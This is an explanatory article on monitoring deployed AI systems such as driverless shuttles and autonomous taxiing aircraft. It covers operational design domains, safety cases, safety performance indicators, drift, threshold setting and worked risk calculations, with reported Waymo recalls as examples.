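# Monitoring deployed AI systems with performance and safety indicators as operating conditions change

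## Why a system that passed its tests can become unsafe in use

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system performs after its release and comparing the results with what its approvers assumed. A developer gathers evidence on particular roads, patients or user questions during a particular period. An authority or a company accepts that evidence and the system goes into use. Conditions then keep changing, but the evidence still describes the earlier ones.

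In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to monitor their systems continuously, in addition to rigorous testing and audited safety management. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

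### What an approval covers

The European Union's rules for driverless shuttles show how much an approval depends on conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route. The approval authority judges such a vehicle's ability to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it was designed to operate safely. An ODD might cover one loop of streets, by day and by night, in dry weather or light rain, but not in snow. The manufacturer sets these boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise them and stop safely when it reaches one.

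The Commission defined a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and comparable situations within the ODD. Manual driving thus provides a baseline, which is the level of performance or risk that the approver accepts at release and that the operator compares with later measurements.

To show that a system meets its baseline, a manufacturer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Part of a shuttle's safety case might be that the shuttle will not strike people who cross its route because its detector finds nearly all of them, as shown by a test on several thousand recorded crossings. Such an argument holds only under its assumptions, and *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators* (2026) relays a recommendation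 to attach indicators to the claims so that the operator can check whether the assumptions still hold.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that machine learning assumes the population behind the data stays fixed, but on the road it changes. Nearly every test result in machine learning depends on this assumption. For example, Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work with a detector that finds traffic cones at construction sites. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall (the share of real cones found) of 95.66%. The sampling error is small with that many cones, but the figure is not a fixed property of the detector because it also depends on the cones in the test. Herd and Heinemann deliberately add uncertainty to the figure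 because the quality of the test data is itself partly unknown.

### An illustrative shuttle fleet

Take a fleet of driverless shuttles on a fixed town route. The fleet and all its figures are illustrative. Its ODD covers the route by day and by night, in dry weather and light rain, and excludes snow. In testing, the pedestrian detector missed 1% of the people who crossed in front of a shuttle by day and 4% of those who crossed at night. One crossing in ten took place at night. The overall miss rate was therefore

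0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 4% = 1.3%

and the approver accepted 1.3% as the baseline for the detector. A miss is not a collision. Another sensor may pick the person up, or the person may see the shuttle and wait.

In 10,000 crossings, the detector misses 90 people by day and 40 at night. Night crossings are a tenth of the total but account for nearly a third of the misses, so the overall miss rate depends heavily on how much the fleet operates at night. Suppose the town extends the evening service and night crossings rise from 10% to 30% of the total. The overall miss rate would rise from 1.3% to 1.9%, even though the detector is the same and every trip is within the ODD. The rate would also reach 1.9% if the traffic stayed the same but haze on the camera lenses raised the night-time miss rate from 4% to 10%.

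| Situation | Night share of crossings | Night miss rate | Day misses per 10,000 crossings | Night misses per 10,000 crossings | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 10% | 4% | 90 | 40 | 1.3% |
| Longer evening service | 30% | 4% | 70 | 120 | 1.9% |
| Hazy lenses | 10% | 10% | 90 | 100 | 1.9% |

An operator who tracks only the overall rate cannot tell whether it changed because evening service was extended or because the lenses became hazy, and so cannot tell whether to reconsider the timetable or clean the lenses.

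### What an operator measures

A key performance indicator (KPI) is any metric an operator tracks to judge how well a system is doing, whether or not it bears on safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, give the example of how smoothly a vehicle corners, which matters to passengers. Sloppy control might also be associated with crashes, but until someone shows a link, the metric measures comfort rather than safety.

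A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Some writers loosely call it a "safety KPI". The shuttle detector's miss rate becomes an SPI once the operator sets a ceiling for it and connects that ceiling to the claim that shuttles will not strike people who cross. The miss rate alone does not show whether the detector is safe enough. In Koopman and Kane's example, a camera misses 1% of what it should detect, and whether that is good enough depends on what the vehicle's other sensors catch and where the vehicle drives.

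Safety indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator, such as a rise in missed pedestrians, is meant to give warning before harm occurs. A lagging indicator, such as the number of collisions, measures harm already done. Collisions are easy to interpret, but by the time there are enough of them to show a pattern, people have been hurt. Missed detections accumulate much faster, but it is harder to show how they relate to injuries. The distinction between the two kinds is less clear in practice. Herd and Heinemann list interventions by human drivers among the lagging indicators, though a driver who intervenes in time has usually prevented the harm.

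To count misses, the operator needs ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome against which to judge an output. Herd and Heinemann run their cone detector in a driving simulator, which holds the true position of every cone, so their software can count the misses frame by frame. A town street has no such record. When the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian, its log contains no sign of one. The operator can know that a person was there only after somebody reviews the footage or compares the detector's output with that of another sensor. The 1.3% was easy to compute in the test, but the same figure is hard to compute in service, where the operator needs it.

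### Where the changes come from

Input drift is a change in the distribution of what the system receives. The longer evening service is an example, because the system receives more dark images and fewer bright ones. Abrecht and colleagues mention the seasons, changes in fashion and the arrival of electric scooters, which are missing from many older training datasets, so a detector would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use the term covariate shift for familiar things that look different because of weather, lighting or the sensor, and semantic shift for changes in the content of the scene, such as a new class of object. By these definitions, the darker winter evenings are a covariate shift and the scooters are a semantic shift.

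Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Suppose the town gives pedestrians priority at a crossing where vehicles used to have it. The camera still records the same image, a person waiting at the kerb, but the right response is now to give way instead of carrying on. Because the images have not changed, a check that compares this month's images with last year's will not detect the problem.

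The system itself changes too. Lenses scratch and sensors age. When a supplier discontinues a camera, the operator fits a newer one whose pictures have slightly different colours. When the developer updates the software, the old test results describe a version the shuttles no longer run. The European Commission requires manufacturers to manage sensor wear over a vehicle's lifetime. It also requires every record of a safety event to include the software version in use at the time. Without that, an investigator would struggle to connect a run of near misses with an update.

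People also change their behavior around the system. Pedestrians learn that the shuttles always brake and start to step out sooner. Passengers hold the doors. Staff change their habits too, and this can be the hardest change to notice because it feels like the result of experience. For example, a depot cleans the lenses every night, then every second night in a busy week, then routinely every third night. This gradual loosening of safety margins in daily operation while no accident occurs is called practical drift.

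These sources overlap because input drift and concept drift describe changes in the data, while worn parts and new habits are causes of such changes. A hazy lens, for example, causes input drift. Pedestrians who step out sooner cause concept drift in the part of the shuttle that predicts where a person at the kerb will go next. Both descriptions are useful because once a statistical test detects a change in the data, the operator has to find the cause in order to fix it.

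### Leaving the design domain, and staying inside it

Some changes take the system outside its ODD. For the shuttles, these include snow, a diversion onto a street outside the approved loop, and a manager lending two vehicles to the next town. Such changes are in principle easier to detect, since the ODD is a list of conditions and a fairly simple program can check position, hour and weather against it.

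Most of the changes described above happen inside the ODD. The shuttles are allowed to run at night, so more night trips break no rule. The new priority at the crossing, the ageing lens, the scooters and the bolder pedestrians all appear on approved streets in approved weather. Dario and colleagues distinguish three problems: inputs that violate the ODD, unfamiliar inputs within it, and errors on inputs similar to the training images. They studied a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They degraded test images with blur, fog and noise but didn't change the data on the aircraft's position and attitude. Their ODD check read only position and attitude, so it could not detect any of the degradation.

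The boundary can also turn out to be in the wrong place, allowing a system to operate in conditions that its operator later decides to restrict. In spring 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) dates the first incident to 20 April, when an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day.

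According to Fox Business, the fault lay in what a car did after it detected the water, so even an accurate count of missed detections would not have revealed it. Regulators also estimated that every recalled vehicle had the defect. Because the cars share software, a gap in the safety case that shows up in one car affects the whole fleet. Other road conditions can also cause unexpected failures. Waymo issued another recall after robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

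### The monitoring loop

The shuttle operator begins monitoring by choosing indicators. For each claim in the safety case, it looks for something measurable that would change if the claim stopped being true. These indicators might include missed pedestrians, hard braking and collisions. The operator also needs to track the share of crossings that happen at night, because the 1.3% depends on that share even though it isn't a measure of failure.

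Next the operator collects data. It must record both the events and the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which the events are counted. Forty misses in 1,000 night crossings match the test result, but forty in 400 would be a serious deterioration. A small fleet builds up exposure slowly, so its operator needs longer to learn anything about rare events. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has begun to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking.

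The operator then compares each indicator with its threshold, and a crossing is called a breach. With any threshold, some time passes between a real change and the alarm it causes. This detection delay can be expressed in days or in exposure. If the lenses haze over in October and the alarm comes in December, the shuttles have run for two months with a worse detector than the one that was approved.

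After a breach, the operator has to investigate whether the change is real or a run of bad luck and, if it is real, what caused it. One vehicle's record is often not enough to tell. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. When a vehicle has such an incident, it may be the one the safety case allowed for or part of a trend, and only the history of the whole fleet can show which.

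The next step is the response, which can range from cleaning a lens to taking the fleet off the road. Waymo's same-day weather restrictions fell between these extremes, since the cars kept running but in fewer conditions. By mid-May, the company was still working on a full remedy, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Last, the operator revises whatever the episode showed to be wrong, which may be the software, the threshold, the operational design domain (ODD) or the safety case. If the problem came from something nobody was measuring, the list of indicators may need revision too. The operator can also make revisions before an indicator crosses its threshold. For automated valet parking, the European Commission now requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. A similar rule would not have covered the shuttle operator's longer evening service, because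 night driving was already in the ODD. But the operator knew the night-time miss rate and could have estimated how the new timetable would affect the traffic. A simple calculation would then have given the 1.9% miss rate before the late service began.

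## Deriving safety indicators from hazards and safety claims

An operator can choose indicators from the data its system already records or derive them from the ways the system could hurt someone. Starting from the data is easier. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic papers and industry articles and found that model performance and drift get much more attention, and have more mature tools, than the responsible use of machine learning. But starting from the possible harms makes an operator less likely to overlook one. A shuttle operator who monitors only the pedestrian detector, for example, may never count the emergency stops that throw passengers to the floor, because the detector's log doesn't record falls.

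### What turns a metric into a safety indicator

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, by Koopman and Kane, defines an SPI as a measured metric that is compared with a threshold to condition a claim in a safety case. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles from the American body Underwriters Laboratories, uses the same definition.

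The metric can describe the vehicle or the work of the people who build and maintain it. Koopman and Kane's examples include maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs and significant defects per thousand lines of code. In aviation, the term covers only metrics from the operational phase.

The value of an SPI has to come from measurement. The 1.9% miss rate for the longer evening service was calculated, so the operator can use it as a warning about a new timetable, but not as an SPI value until somebody has counted real crossings.

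The threshold turns the metric into a yes-or-no result. It may be a simple maximum, such as six misses per hundred crossings, or a complicated test of whether the vehicle's speed and position lie within a safe region.

An SPI differs from a KPI in that it is tied to a safety claim. Under UL 4600, everything related to safety belongs in the safety case, so a metric that bears on no claim there is by definition not a safety metric. Smooth cornering, for example, is only a KPI unless some claim depends on it.

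The same signal could have a different status in a different safety case. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists a 2020 incident in which a low-speed shuttle in Ohio made an emergency stop for a false alarm and a passenger was hurt. If the town's operator claims that its shuttles will not knock standing passengers over, the rate of hard stops, with an upper limit, becomes an SPI. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, lists acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) among its leading indicators, since jerky driving can mean that the vehicle keeps correcting itself or that its sensors need calibration.

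A breached threshold is stronger evidence against a safety claim than an unbreached one is for it. If a claim is true, its metric should stay within the threshold, so a breach means the claim is false unless it happened by chance, which the operator has to rule out. But the metric can also stay within the threshold when the claim is false, because an indicator captures only some of the ways a claim can fail. Suppose people in wheelchairs make one in 500 crossings and the shuttle's detector misses a fifth of them. The overall miss rate would rise only from 1.3% to about 1.34%, too little for any sensible ceiling to catch, but the claim that the detector finds nearly everyone would be false for people in wheelchairs.

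An SPI tests the safety argument, often over months and across the whole fleet, whereas a monitor inside a vehicle reacts within moments and may stop the vehicle. Koopman and Kane note that for many SPI breaches, there is nothing the individual vehicle can do in response.

### From a hazard to a list of indicators

The shuttle operator's first hazard (a condition that can lead to harm) is a shuttle that drives towards a person on the road without slowing down in time. The top safety claim for this hazard might be that the shuttles strike people no more often than manually driven minibuses would on the same route. Collisions are too rare for a small fleet to test that claim directly, so the operator has to break the claim into smaller ones that it can check sooner.

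Koopman gives a simple pattern. The claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians rests on three smaller ones: it detects them, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it cannot steer around them. A shuttle on a fixed route has little room to steer, so its operator might claim instead that:

- the sensors find a person early enough for ordinary braking;
- the shuttle then stops, or passes at a safe distance;
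- the lenses and brakes stay in the condition that the tests assumed;
- when a shuttle stops and asks for help, a remote assistant in the control room responds before the stopped vehicle becomes a danger itself.

Some safety claims should cover particular groups of people. Koopman and Widen argue that a low average risk is not enough if a vehicle shifts risk onto vulnerable people. The shuttles would therefore need a separate claim about wheelchair users, and probably another about children.

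The next step is to choose a metric. For the claim that the sensors find people early enough at night, the operator first has to define a miss. Here, a miss means that the camera's detector has not found the person by the point when ordinary braking must begin. The shuttle may still find the person after a miss and brake hard.

For the threshold, the operator needs to know what happens after a miss. Say each shuttle also carries a laser scanner, and in testing the scanner missed one in twenty of the people whom the camera had missed. At the approved night-time miss rate, both sensors miss

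4% × 5% = 0.2%

of the people who cross at night, or 2 in 1,000. If the safety case allows 3 in 1,000, the camera can miss up to 6%, because 6% × 5% = 0.3%. That gives the ceiling. The hazy lenses, with a 10% miss rate, would push the joint figure to 5 in 1,000.

The 5% is the least well supported number in this calculation, because a test with 10,000 crossings would contain 130 camera misses and only six or seven people missed by both sensors. It can also change in service. For example, a child stepping out between parked cars is hard for both sensors to see. If the scanner began to miss 10% of the people missed by the camera, both sensors would miss 4 people in 1,000, while the camera's own miss rate stayed at 4%. The operator therefore needs a separate indicator for joint misses. Koopman's examples of SPIs include the rate at which several sensors fail together.

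The exposure for this claim is the number of night crossings. Kilometres would be easier to count, but driving on an empty road at night adds kilometres without testing whether the shuttle can detect people.

The last item is the data source, which often determines whether an indicator is practical. Staff could review a random sample of night footage, including stretches in which neither sensor reported anyone, since any joint misses would be there. For collisions and near misses, Perren and colleagues recommend looking beyond the vehicle to police reports, insurance records and data from roadside equipment. A severe crash can destroy the recorder, so the vehicles' own data may underrepresent severe events. Vehicle logs are also ambiguous, because a proximity alert cannot show whether the vehicle hit a pedestrian or the pedestrian brushed past it.

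Perren and colleagues also suggest that an operator ask whether each candidate indicator is likely to correlate with harm, whether any threshold can separate good driving from bad, whether it covers all road users, and whether comparable data exist for human drivers. They expect thresholds to be easier to set for a slow vehicle in one known place, because its normal behaviour varies less, and this helps the shuttle operator, who knows every crossing on the route.

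Repeating the exercise for passengers who fall inside the shuttle produces indicators that can worsen as those for missed pedestrians improve. The developer could reduce missed pedestrians by making the detector more sensitive, but the shuttles would then brake more often for shadows and plastic bags. An operator who tracked only misses would see the improvement but not the extra braking. The list below covers both hazards, and all its figures are illustrative.

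| Indicator | Kind | Claim it tests | Threshold and exposure | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People missed by the camera at night | Leading | The camera finds nearly everyone in time | 6 per 100 night crossings | Reviewed sample of footage |
| People missed by both sensors at night | Leading | The scanner finds most people the camera misses | 3 per 1,000 night crossings | Reviewed footage, roadside camera |
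| Share of crossings at night | Leading | Traffic resembles the traffic in the test | 15 per 100 crossings | Trip logs, roadside counts |
| Passes within one metre of a person, above walking pace | Leading | The shuttle stops or keeps a safe distance | 2 per 10,000 crossings | Laser scanner, reviewed footage |
| Emergency stops with nothing in the way | Leading | Braking does not endanger passengers | 1 per 1,000 km | Braking log, reviewed footage |
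| Nightly lens inspections missed or failed | Leading | Lenses stay as clean as in the test | 2 per 100 scheduled inspections | Depot records, spot checks |
| Help requests unanswered after 30 seconds | Leading | A stopped shuttle gets help before it becomes a danger | 1 per 100 requests | Control-room log |
| Collisions with pedestrians | Lagging | Shuttles strike people no more often than minibuses would | 1 per million km | Vehicle data, police and insurance reports |
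| Passengers injured by a fall | Lagging | Passengers are as safe as on a minibus | 1 per 200,000 trips | Passenger reports, insurance claims |

By tracking night crossings and the night-time miss rate separately, the operator can distinguish the two changes that each raised the overall miss rate to 1.9%. With the longer evening service, night crossings would exceed their ceiling but the night-time miss rate would stay at 4%. Hazy lenses would instead push that rate above its ceiling, with no change in traffic.

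### What UL 4600 requires

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It also covers support services, infrastructure and maintenance where safety depends on them, so the shuttle's safety case should cover the depot and control room as well as the sensors.

The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation behind it. A vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk meets the safety case's definition of acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this leaves whoever writes the safety case to decide what "safe" means. The shuttle operator must therefore justify the 6% ceiling on night-time misses.

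According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, an independent assessor must review the safety case, but the assessor can work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The company does not have to publish the case. An assessor working this way would notice an indicator with no claim attached more readily than a ceiling set twice as high as it should be.

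According to Ratiu and colleagues, the standard requires the developer to put SPIs into the safety case, collect data on breaches and use that data to improve the vehicle. The developer must also record which version of a component each measurement belongs to, so that a shuttle operator who replaces a camera does not mix the old camera's misses with the new one's. Before a software update, the developer must consider whether the SPIs need to change.

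UL also rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. Deaths, for example, are too rare to show quickly that a fleet is safe. British urban roads see about 4.84 deaths per billion vehicle miles, and Perren and colleagues calculate that low-speed automated vehicles would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they match this rate. A hundred vehicles running day and night at 20 mph would need almost 35 years. A much more dangerous fleet would be detected sooner, but only after it had caused deaths.

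Leading indicators avoid that wait, but Perren and colleagues concede that nobody has established how the ones they propose correlate with harm, and that this can't be done before the vehicles are in use. As a partial remedy, UL strongly recommends estimating risk from leading metrics, comparing the estimate with later results from lagging metrics, and recalibrating. If close passes on the shuttle route halved and minor collisions did not, the operator would have reason to doubt that close passes predict collisions. A small fleet may wait years for that comparison, even if it counts the most minor injuries, so some of its leading indicators will rest on engineering judgment for a long time.

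### From barriers to a risk estimate

An operator can tell from a breach which claim has failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024) criticise existing methods for this in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* and propose a way to calculate the change. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. The accident to prevent is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

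They use a bow-tie diagram. At its centre is the loss of control, when the aircraft strays further from the centreline than the rules allow. On the left are the threats that could cause it, such as a controller malfunction or centreline markings not visible to the camera. On the right is the excursion that could follow. Four of the barriers along the paths between them act before the loss of control: a runtime monitor, a backup controller, redundancy and "perception failover", which disengages the neural network when the position deviates too far. Another barrier, emergency braking, acts afterwards.

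A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works in the given conditions. If the barriers on a path fail independently, the risk along that path is the probability of the threat multiplied by each barrier's probability of failure. The shuttle's 4% × 5% is the same calculation, with the laser scanner as the barrier behind the camera.

Denney and Pai begin with a target of at most one excursion per million taxi operations across all conditions. They then consider taxiing at 25 knots at dusk on a wet runway, with low visibility and no crosswind. If a tenth of all operations take place in this context, a million operations include 100,000 of them, and the indicator becomes at most one excursion per 100,000 operations in the context. At that rate, this context alone would account for one excursion per million total operations, leaving no allowance for the other nine-tenths. An operator using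 the method would therefore have to divide the allowance among contexts. Giving this context half would limit it to one excursion per 200,000 of its operations.

Waiting for 100,000 wet evenings to find out that something has gone wrong would take too long, so the barriers need their own indicators. In the example, the perception failover fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 24/32, or 0.75. Denney and Pai then require slightly better performance in service, setting the indicator at no more than 2 failures in 10 operations.

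Once in service, the barrier fails 4 times in 10, a clear breach. Denney and Pai update their estimate with Bayes' theorem, which for this kind of count comes down to pooling the old results and the new:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.71

The ten operations alone would have given 0.60, but the 32 tests outweigh them. Pooling the two makes sense if the tests resemble actual service, as Denney and Pai assume. If conditions have changed since the tests, the earlier successes make the pooled figure understate the deterioration, so an operator monitoring for such changes should also look at the figure from the ten operations alone.

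The four failures also suggest that the camera loses sight of the markings more often than expected, so the estimated probability of that threat rises from 5% to 6.7%. With both revisions, the estimated risk of an excursion rises from 1.6 to about 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is 1.49 times the approved baseline.

Neither figure meets the limit of one in 100,000. Denney and Pai instead judge acceptability by broad risk categories, and both figures fall into the category "low". They offer the numbers as illustrations, so the mismatch does not undermine the method, but it shows that a coarse category can hide an increase of nearly half. Their software also calculates with only the average of each estimate, so it reports the final risk without a margin of uncertainty, even though one input is based on ten operations.

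### How practical drift builds up

The perception failover in this example got worse because the operator wanted to free the runway sooner and let the neural network stay in control through larger deviations than the safety case had specified. The change helped the service, and no aircraft left the runway. Practical drift usually begins this way. Denney and Pai compare it to driving at the speed of traffic when traffic exceeds the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but is generally riskier.

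Their most useful instruction here is that the operator must keep counting failures by the original definition, even after changing how the barrier works. If the operator had redefined a failure to suit the new setting, some or all of the four failures would have disappeared from the record, along with the evidence that the margin had shrunk.

The operator then relaxes a second barrier by tolerating larger deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later and its integrity drops to about 0.96. The estimated risk rises to 24 per 100,000 operations, fifteen times the baseline. Even so, a run of 1,000 operations in these conditions would pass without an excursion almost four times in five, and months without one would look like proof that the changes were harmless.

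A single risk ratio can be misleading, so Denney and Pai suggest fitting a line through successive values. A steady upward slope would reveal drift even if each step looked acceptable by itself.

They distinguish practical drift from drift in the operating environment, which originates outside the system. In the calculation, practical drift lowers the integrity of a barrier, while a change in the weather or the traffic raises the probability of a threat. For the shuttles, the depot has weakened a barrier by cleaning the lenses every third night, and the longer evening service has made a threat more frequent.

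The depot can also make the indicator misleading by changing the inspection schedule. The threshold in the table allows two missed or failed inspections per hundred scheduled, and the safety case assumes nightly inspections. If the depot manager changes the schedule to every third night, the number of missed inspections falls to zero while the lenses get dirtier. The operator therefore has to count missed inspections against the schedule in the safety case, not the current rota.

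### From a system target to a requirement on the model

Denney and Pai measure a component and work out what the measurements imply for the system. Developers also need to work in the other direction, from the system's tolerable risk to the error rate that a neural network may have. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft braking system that looks for No Entry signs on the ground and warns the pilots.

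Because the pilots also watch for the signs themselves, a failure of the alert counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to divide this limit among the components. The learned sign detector is allowed to fail to report a sign on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

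The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 produce a detection. It therefore fails when 7 or more images produce a miss. If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The sum equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, so the detector must find the sign in at least 90% of images.

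With the six-of-twelve rule, 90% recall per image yields only about 5 missed signs in 100,000, though 90% may sound lax for an aircraft. The same rule makes the system very sensitive to deterioration. If the miss rate per image doubled to 20%, the formula would give about 390 missed signs in 100,000, nearly eighty times as many. A drop in recall from 90% to 80% looks modest on a dashboard, and only the system calculation shows how many more signs would be missed.

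The calculation assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, but in video they are not. Consecutive frames look alike, and a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so a patch of glare that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 frames succeed or fail together, a 10% miss rate per image means that the system misses 10% of the signs. Pai accepts that the assumption fails but defends it as a way to set requirements, provided that engineers then verify the detector on realistic, correlated sequences. This verification is important because a detector can meet the 10% requirement on separate images and still miss far too many signs. An operator should therefore count missed signs as well as missed images, just as the shuttle operator should count people missed by both sensors.

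Proving even the per-image figure takes a lot of data. To estimate the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, Pai needs at least 26,393 independent samples. He describes this as a pessimistic bound that other methods could lower. Like any test result, the estimated error rate holds only until the inputs drift.

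These indicators could not have been derived from average accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. If one image in a hundred from the shuttle's camera shows a person crossing, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how the voting draft of UL 4600 avoids this problem for perception. To support a claim that perception works acceptably, a manufacturer must give at least two separate rates, one for missed objects and one for reported objects that were not there. Pai's requirements cover only missed signs, and he acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes them too optimistic.

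Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Missing a person on the pavement sixty metres away lowers a detector's accuracy as much as missing one three metres in front of the bumper. For the shuttle's safety case, the operator would have to count misses among people who are in or about to enter the shuttle's path, within its stopping distance.

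## Setting thresholds and telling real deterioration from chance

The shuttle operator's 6% ceiling on night-time misses follows from the safety case. To use it, the operator needs to know what miss rate to expect when nothing is wrong, and how far the observed rate can differ from it by chance.

### Choosing a baseline

In the acceptance test, the detector missed 40 of the 1,000 people who crossed at night. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is about 3% to 5.4%. The choice of test data can introduce a much larger error. Many developers use a random split, in which they shuffle all their recordings, train on most of them and test on the rest. The test data then come from the same devices, people and days as the training data, unlike the data the detector will process in service.

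Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured this error in two old German mines. Their models locate a person from a smartphone's readings of the local magnetic field, since satellite signals don't reach underground. In the first mine, they trained 112 model configurations and tested each in three ways. They scored the models by precision, the share of a model's reports of a given location that were correct, averaged over all locations.

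| Test data | Median precision | Median shortfall against the random split (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same recordings | 0.992 | – |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 | 0.143 (0.114 to 0.163) |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.532 | 0.413 (0.336 to 0.443) |

The shortfalls are medians of the differences within each configuration, so they don't equal the differences between the medians. The second mine showed the same pattern. Its best model fell from 0.999 on the random split to 0.826 with a new phone, and the best model for a new person reached 0.611.

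Part of the explanation is that the test data were near-copies of the training data. A model reads up to 14 seconds of measurements at a time, and if each stretch starts one sample after the last, neighbouring stretches share 99.86% of their content. A random split puts one in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. The random split was also a poor guide to choosing a model. Once Platte and colleagues excluded one type of input that never worked, the models' ranking on the random split had no detectable relation to their ranking with new phones or new people.

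Suppose an operator reads 0.99 in the test report and sets an alarm for any precision below 0.95. The alarm goes off on the first day that a new person carries a new phone, although nothing has deteriorated since release. The operator looks for a fault that doesn't exist, and after a few weeks will probably lower the floor until the alarms stop, at which point it only reflects how the system happens to perform. The shuttles could have the same problem. If the developer took training and test crossings from the same vehicles on the same evenings, the 4% might be 8% on the street, which is above the ceiling from the start. Holding out whole vehicles and whole weeks would give a more realistic baseline.

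The metric also has to measure the same thing over time. Platte and colleagues returned to the first mine after 34 months with unchanged models, but could reach only 42 of the 95 original locations (counting each direction of travel separately). For the best type of input, precision over all 95 had dropped from 0.656 to 0.187. Half of that drop came from the 53 closed locations, which scored zero because nobody could walk there. Precision on the remaining 42 was 0.422. This restricted score leaves out every report that places a person in a closed section, and two types of input produced such reports more than 40% of the time, so Platte and colleagues count these reports separately.

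They also object to basing release on averages, because a developer ships the result of one training run. They trained one configuration 77 times, and 34 runs collapsed into reporting a single location, yet the mean precision was 0.325, far above the 0.011 expected from guessing. They allow a roll-out only if the 5% quantile, the level that all but the worst twentieth of runs exceed, is several times better than guessing, a standard this configuration falls far short of. Applying the rule takes many training runs, because a developer needs at least 59 to put a 95% lower bound on that quantile without assuming the shape of the distribution.

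Another approach is to measure the baseline after release. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends collecting production data over a representative period, and warns that the results may differ from the release criteria. This baseline is a good reference for detecting change because it comes from the actual streets and vehicles. But if the shuttles had been unsafe from the first week, an 8% miss rate would be treated as normal. The operator therefore needs both baselines. It should compare early service with the approved baseline to learn whether the test was right, and later months with early service to learn whether anything has changed.

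### Counting rare harm

Suppose the shuttles' safety case allows at most one injury collision per million trips. The obvious rule is to count collisions over each million trips and declare a breach if there are two or more. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the count follows the Poisson distribution. When a window should contain m collisions on average, the probability of exactly k is

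P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

For a fleet exactly at the limit, m is 1. The chance of no collision is e⁻¹, or 36.8%, and the chance of exactly one is the same. That leaves 26.4% for two or more, so this fleet breaches the threshold in about one window in four even though it meets its target. For a fleet at twice the permitted rate, m is 2. The chance of no collision is 13.5% and the chance of exactly one is 27.1%, so this fleet passes in 40.6% of windows.

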